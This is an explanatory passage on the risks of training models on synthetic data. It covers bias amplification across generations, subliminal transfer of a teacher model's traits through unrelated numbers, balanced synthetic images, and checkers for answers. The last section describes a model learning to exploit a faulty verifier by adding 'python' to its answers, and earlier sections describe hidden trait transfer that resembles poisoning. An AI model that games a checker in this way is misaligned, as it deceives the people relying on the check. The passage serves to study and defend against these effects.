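Small biases can grow when each model's output becomes training data for the next. One reason is that generators favour common cases. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to sampling from the densest regions of the data. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), student models can therefore acquire "an amplified, caricatured version of the teacher's social biases".

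A language model's temperature setting shows how this could happen. At temperature τ, the model chooses each option with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the probability it learned. Suppose a model has learned that 60% of engineers are men. If it writes biographies at a temperature of 0.5, 69% of the engineers in them will be men. If a second model learns from these biographies and writes at the same temperature, the figure will rise to 84%, and a third model trained on the second's biographies will raise it to 96%.

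Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tracked bias across up to 40 generations of image classifiers. The classifiers had to tell low digits from high ones, and each digit's colour marked which of two groups it belonged to. The first classifier learned from generated images labelled by a separate model, and each later one learned from its predecessor's labels. On handwritten digits and house numbers, accuracy fell by 10–15% over the 40 generations. On house numbers, the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable answers grew by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

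Scoring each classifier against its predecessor's labels would have missed all of this, because by that measure the classifiers were almost 100% accurate and had no gap in error rates between the groups. This is the problem of biased reference labels again, except that here the labels become less accurate with every generation.

The damage was greater when Wyllie and colleagues also retrained the image generator on its own output. On celebrity photographs, the smaller group eventually disappeared from the generated images. Using real images for half of the training data slowed the decline. They also tried to fill each training batch with equal numbers of examples from every combination of group and label. This narrowed the difference between groups in favourable answers, but on handwritten digits the gap in error rates began to grow after generation 15.

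Language models can also become more biased without an obvious loss of quality. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that one measure of social bias rose from 0.509 to 1.020 as a model was repeatedly trained on synthetic text, while its general language performance stayed stable.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In the studies so far, someone reading the synthetic data could at least in principle have found the bias. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that have no visible connection with it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of the original experiments:

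1. Tell the teacher in its instructions that it loves, for example, owls.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a student, starting from the same base model as the teacher, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Fine-tune a control student on numbers from a model without the instruction.
5. Ask both students for their favourite animal.

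The control works like the second model in a two-definition test, so a consistent difference between the students must come from the teachers' data.

The experiment confirmed the effect, but its strength varied widely. In the most extreme case reported, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. Chess moves transmitted traits less strongly than numbers did, and a Ministral model hardly changed after training on either. A simple classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing a teacher's numbers from the control's (an AUC of 0.53).

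The explanation that Cloud and colleagues proposed depends on a shared base model. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights and that the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One training step towards the teacher's output, with squared error and step size η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

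Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This guarantee does not hold for models with different starting weights, because their derivatives differ. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between independently initialised models.

Later work shows that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of trials with small Pythia and OLMo language models. A trial counted as a success when the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

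| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

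Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its numbers, transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer is easier to explain because those probabilities include the words for animals, and removing those words from a version of this training greatly reduced the effect.

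Researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did observe it when fine-tuning all the weights of a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that it depended on the system prompt. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Before fine-tuning, it named wolves in 8.9%.

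*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds the effect in eight further tasks, beyond numbers, and presents a method for detecting and blocking it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other texts. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when the texts contradicted it.

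Nothing in these datasets is mislabelled, since a random number has no correct value, so inspecting examples one at a time would catch little. Developers can instead record which model produced the data and test that model for unwanted traits. In these experiments, researchers gave the teachers mostly harmless preferences, so it is less clear how strongly a teacher's naturally acquired biases would spread in this way.

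### Balanced synthetic images

A generator trained on other data can also contribute information that a biased dataset lacks. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of landbirds, 95% of them on land, and 1,000 of waterbirds, 95% of them on water. A classifier can do well on this dataset using only the background. A developer can use an image generator to produce more photographs of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, because the generator learned about birds and backgrounds from other pictures.

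Simply adding those images to the collection may not work. Balancing it takes 900 synthetic landbirds on water and 900 synthetic waterbirds on land, after which the background is unrelated to the type of bird in the collection as a whole. But every synthetic picture of water shows a landbird, while 95% of the real ones show a waterbird. A network that can recognise synthetic images by small flaws can learn one rule for them and keep the old shortcut for real photographs. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that, under their assumptions, no mixture of this kind removes every such clue.

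Their solution is to train the network first on a balanced set of synthetic images alone, then fine-tune it on the biased real ones. One test used photographs of faces in which a person's sex predicted whether they were smiling in 90% to 99.9% of cases. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the combination of sex and expression it handled worst, averaged over several degrees of bias.

| First stage of training | Worst-group accuracy |
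|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 58.9% |
| Synthetic images with the same bias as the real ones | 69.6% |
| Balanced synthetic images | 82.3% |

Almost half of the improvement came from adding synthetic images that were as biased as the real ones. Balancing the synthetic images added another 12.7 points. On a set of animal photographs, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% when the model trained on synthetic images first and 59.6% when it trained on real images first.

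The prompts balanced the data by requesting equal numbers of each combination, but they did not control characteristics they left out, such as age or skin colour. Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the generator, Stable Diffusion, has its own biases and sometimes fails to draw the requested combination. Similarly, a generator trained on another hospital's outlines would avoid the first hospital's habits but could introduce the second's.

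### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can supply correct answers that the generator lacks. If a language model adds long numbers correctly only 40% of the time, a program can discard its wrong sums and leave a training set with no label errors. In the inequality, the information about which sums are correct comes from C.

Keeping only correct answers can leave hard problems under-represented in the training data. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nine tenths of the remaining examples will be easy. Developers can compensate by generating more attempts at the hard problems.

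A faulty checker adds its own systematic errors, which the model then learns. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier accepted any answer containing "python", and the model learned this error.

A simplified calculation shows how a rare loophole can become common. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain "python" and are wrong, and that 40% of the others are right. In the first round, 97.5% of the accepted answers are correct, so a small spot check would probably not cause concern. But answers with "python" always pass, while the others pass only 40% of the time. If developers retrain the model on the accepted answers and its arithmetic does not improve, the odds of using "python" grow by a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5 each round. About half of all answers contain it after five rounds, and 99% after ten. If the checker instead accepted some wrong answers at random, regardless of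 wording, answers with "python" would pass less often than the others and become rarer.

Use of the loophole grows more slowly if the model gets better at arithmetic, and stops growing once honest answers always pass. This suggests a faulty checker is most dangerous on problems the model cannot yet solve. Developers can look for loopholes by running a second, separately written checker on a sample of accepted answers in every round, and by watching for words or formats that suddenly become common.

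No program can compute whether a comment is toxic or where the hippocampus ends in a blurred image. Developers can use a second model to check the generator's labels for such tasks, but this helps only where the two models make different errors. If both mistake heated comments for toxic ones, the checker will approve every heated comment labeled toxic.
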